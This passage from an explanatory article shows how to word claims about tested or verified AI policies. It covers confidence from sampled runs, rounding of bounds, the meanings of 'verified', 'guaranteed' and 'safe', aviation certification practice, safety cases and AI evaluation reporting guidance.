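The sentence about 299 clean runs follows a sound procedure, but its conclusion is false for this policy, whose failure probability of 1/99 is slightly above 1%. The procedure allows some errors of this kind. Calculating the probability that a policy is safe from its clean runs also requires knowing how common safe policies were before testing. Suppose a developer's policies are of two kinds, with failure probabilities of 0.5% and 2%. A policy of the better kind passes all 299 runs about 22% of the time, and one of the worse kind about 0.24% of the time. If half of all the policies are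 of the better kind, a policy with 299 clean runs has a 99% probability of being one of them. If only one policy in 100 is of the better kind, that probability is 49%.

Rounding can also make a correct sentence false. The worst case in the interval model is 0.015/0.985, or about 1.5228%, so a bound of "at most 1.52%" is slightly too low. Upper bounds should be rounded up and lower bounds down. This matters most near the limit, where a failure probability of 2.004%, rounded to two decimal places, would appear to meet a 2% requirement.

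### What published claims leave out

An abstract can easily lose a qualification that the body of the paper includes. In the abstract of their paper on importance-driven testing, Pranger and colleagues write that any safety property assured by the pessimistic estimate is "formally proven to hold for the policy". In the body they add "under the given model" and limit the result to the state for which they computed the estimate. Their definitions also attach a step limit, possibly infinite, to every estimate. The abstract calls the method model-based, so specialists will probably infer that the proof depends on the model, but other readers may think it holds wherever the policy is used.

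The abstract also introduces this result with the words "Guaranteed Safety". The method guarantees only that its verdict is correct, and the verdict may be that the policy is unsafe. The guarantee doesn't cover the version for very large models, which passes some states because similar ones passed. A more accurate sentence would be "In the given model, if the pessimistic estimate for a state meets the limit, the policy also meets it when started from that state."

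Marzari and colleagues write in their survey that probabilistic methods for whole runs provide "formal confidence guarantees rather than absolute safety". They also note that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, which limits the quote's suggestion that other methods provide absolute safety. They list as an open question whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to the policy together with its environment, or to a set of possible environments.

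For the two-route policy, all three kinds of guarantee are available, and they are different claims:

- The policy never rushes on the ledge.
- In the model, it falls from A with probability 1/99.
- In every model within the stated ranges, it falls from A with probability at most 1.53%.

A report that says only "we verified the policy" could mean any of them.

### "Tested", "verified", "guaranteed" and "safe"

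The word "testing" can describe any of the five methods, so "tested" is nearly always true and not very informative. It becomes useful when the report also gives the kind and number of tests, such as "one query on the ledge" or "299 runs from A".

"Verified" is more of a problem because its meaning depends on the field. Researchers in formal methods use it for a mathematical proof. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines verification more broadly, as confirming with objective evidence that requirements are met. The evidence can come from "analysis, mathematical reasoning and/or tests", as quoted in the textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)*. Under this definition, an engineer could call a policy verified based on tests alone. By contrast, the aviation standard DO-178C warns that "verification is not simply testing", according to *Relation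 to safety standards*, a page by AbsInt, which sells analysis tools.

Standards for AI haven't settled the terms either. In August 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. Its first request is for comments on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

*Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2025), a draft international standard from ISO/IEC, uses "sound" in two incompatible senses. It first describes soundness as the ability to identify all valid behaviours. It then calls a process sound if a property holds whenever the process reports that it does, which is the usual sense. A tool that rejects every policy is sound in the second sense but not in the first, because it identifies no valid behaviour. ISO sent this draft back to its committee in October 2025, and a second ISO/IEC draft from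 2026 is now on sale.

Until "verified" has a settled meaning, "proved" is clearer when there is a proof, and the name of the method is clearer when there isn't. Jeannin and colleagues similarly called their check of the ACAS X table a test because it covered only the grid points.

A report can call a result "guaranteed" if a sound method has proved it and the same sentence states the conditions, as in "guaranteed in the model". The word is best avoided for results from sampled runs, because many readers will take it as a promise about the policy.

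"Safe" is the hardest of the four to justify. Many papers define it as a technical term. Pranger and colleagues call a state safe if the policy meets the chosen limit from there, so with a limit of 2% the ledge is safe, although one walker in 99 falls from it. This works within a paper, but people who quote the conclusion tend to leave out the definition. "Meets the 2% limit in the model" avoids the problem.

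In ordinary use, "safe" describes a system in its real surroundings, which engineers assess through validation. *Validation (glossary)*, in the online systems engineering reference SEBoK, quotes the ISO definition of validation as confirmation that a product fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. In the textbook chapter's example, a company verifies that a box it sells performs its task, and a customer then has to validate that the box works under the conditions in their own system. Likewise, a developer can prove that a policy meets the limit in a published model, but an operator still has to find out whether the model fits their ledge.

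According to the chapter, neither of the two words covers software that meets its specification but acts badly in circumstances that nobody foresaw. A two-route policy under which many walkers sprain an ankle without falling would be an example.

### How aviation treats assumptions

Aviation has detailed rules for using proofs as evidence. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, covers formal methods in the certification of airborne software. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, described the proposed rules in 2010, while their group was still drafting them. A developer who relies on a formal analysis has to meet three conditions:

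1. Every notation has a precise, mathematically defined meaning.
2. The developer justifies that the method is sound, so that it never reports a property as true when it may be false.
3. The developer describes and justifies every assumption, for example about the target computer or the range of the data.

The third condition is the hardest to meet when a policy is tested against a model, because every transition probability is an assumption. A tester who writes that *step* leads to a fall with probability 0.01 would also have to say where the 0.01 came from and why it is credible.

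Other parts of the proposal correspond to items in the list above. If a developer analyses the source code, they must also show that the property still holds in the program that runs on the aircraft. The equivalent for a neural network is to show that the deployed file is the one the tester queried, or that compressing the network didn't change its decisions.

A reviewer must also confirm that the formal requirement is at least as strict as the informal one. For example, `P<=0.02 [ F "fall" ]` limits the risk of a fall on a single trip to 2%, so it would be too weak if the operator had meant at most a 2% chance of any fall in 1,000 trips.

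Brown and colleagues also explain that the usual measures of test coverage are meaningless for a formal analysis. A proof covers its requirement completely, but it can't show whether the developer forgot another requirement. They therefore propose a separate demonstration that the set of requirements is complete, and testing of the final program remains mandatory.

NASA commissioned worked examples in 2012 because it expected developers to need more help than the DO-333 supplement gave them. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* presents three, which apply theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a flight guidance system. According to its abstract, the material doesn't represent a complete certification effort. One plain sentence like this is often enough to make clear what wasn't checked.

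### Assumptions in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In a safety case for the two-route policy, the top claim might be that walkers on a particular ledge fall on at most 2% of trips. The calculation of 1/99 supports one part of this claim. The rest depends on the premises that connect the model to the real ledge, and each premise needs its own evidence, such as measurements of the ledge or a review by people who know it.

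Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw such arguments, has a separate symbol for assumptions, which makes them easy to find but doesn't verify them. If nobody has measured the ledge, the top claim should be conditional: "walkers fall on at most 2% of trips if *step* leads to a fall with probability at most 0.0198". This claim assumes the rest of the model is correct. An operator can then decide whether to measure the ledge or fence it off.

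### Guidance on reporting AI evaluations

Most evaluations of language models have no model of the environment with known probabilities, so evaluators can report only samples. *EvalCards* (2025), one of several recent proposals for a standard reporting format, argues that reporting standards haven't kept pace with the use of evaluations. Official guidance has started to appear, and much of it also applies to sampled runs of a policy.

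In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published advice for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* asks them to define what they are measuring before they start and to state what they have excluded. It says this is because a precise definition limits the claims that the results can support. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that results under test conditions carry over to real ones. An evaluator who applies a result about a model directly to the real world has not demonstrated this.

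NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, separates claims about accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from claims about accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Evaluators often confuse the two. Claims about the larger population need a wider interval because they must account for the choice of questions. In data from 22 language models, some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed set but not on the larger population.

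The same distinction applies to start states. A tester who runs a policy many times from each of 50 starts may know the average failure rate over those 50 very precisely. A claim about similar starts is less certain, however many runs the tester adds from the same 50, and it assumes that the 50 are representative.

The need to state the confidence level predates AI evaluation. NIST's *Reporting Uncertainty*, part of a general guide to measurement, calls for reporting an expanded uncertainty with its coverage factor, the multiplier used to obtain it. Without the coverage factor or a confidence level, "plus or minus 0.01" is ambiguous, because the same width can go with different confidence levels.

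Researchers at Princeton want evaluators to report reliability as well as accuracy. They quote an ISO definition of reliability as performing without failure "for a given time interval, under given conditions", so a claim of reliability is incomplete unless it states the time interval and conditions. They also warn against presenting a single run as evidence of reliable capability. In their own study of 14 models, they ran each task five times. Five runs can reveal inconsistent behaviour but can't establish that failures on a task are rare, because even five successes show only that the failure probability is below about 45%, at 95% confidence.

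### Keeping the claim readable

Nobody will read a sentence with nine qualifications, but most of them can go in a table or an appendix. Any qualification whose removal would make the claim broader has to stay in the sentence. The words "in the model" have to stay, for example, because without them the sentence would claim something nobody has shown. The policy's version number can move, since leaving it out gives readers less information but doesn't broaden the claim.

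By this test, a claim needs the model, the property and the quantifier, which here means the starts and runs it covers and any probability or confidence level. They fit into one sentence:

A report can state the result as "In [model], from [starting conditions], the policy [has the property] [on every run, or with probability at least p, or with probability at most p]." If the probability was estimated by sampling, the sentence also includes "at c% confidence."

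For the two-route policy, this gives "In the two-route model, from A, the policy falls with probability at most 2%," which is true as it stands. The form also works for larger systems, so Katz and colleagues' result becomes "In the encounter model, from every state 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, the network leads to a near-collision with probability below 0.0605."

Abstracts and headlines need the short form most, because people quote them without the rest of the text. Pranger and colleagues could have fixed their abstract by adding "under the given model". If a title has no room even for that, it is better to leave out the number than the mention of a model, as in "Policy meets its fall limit in simulation", which is vague but doesn't claim too much.
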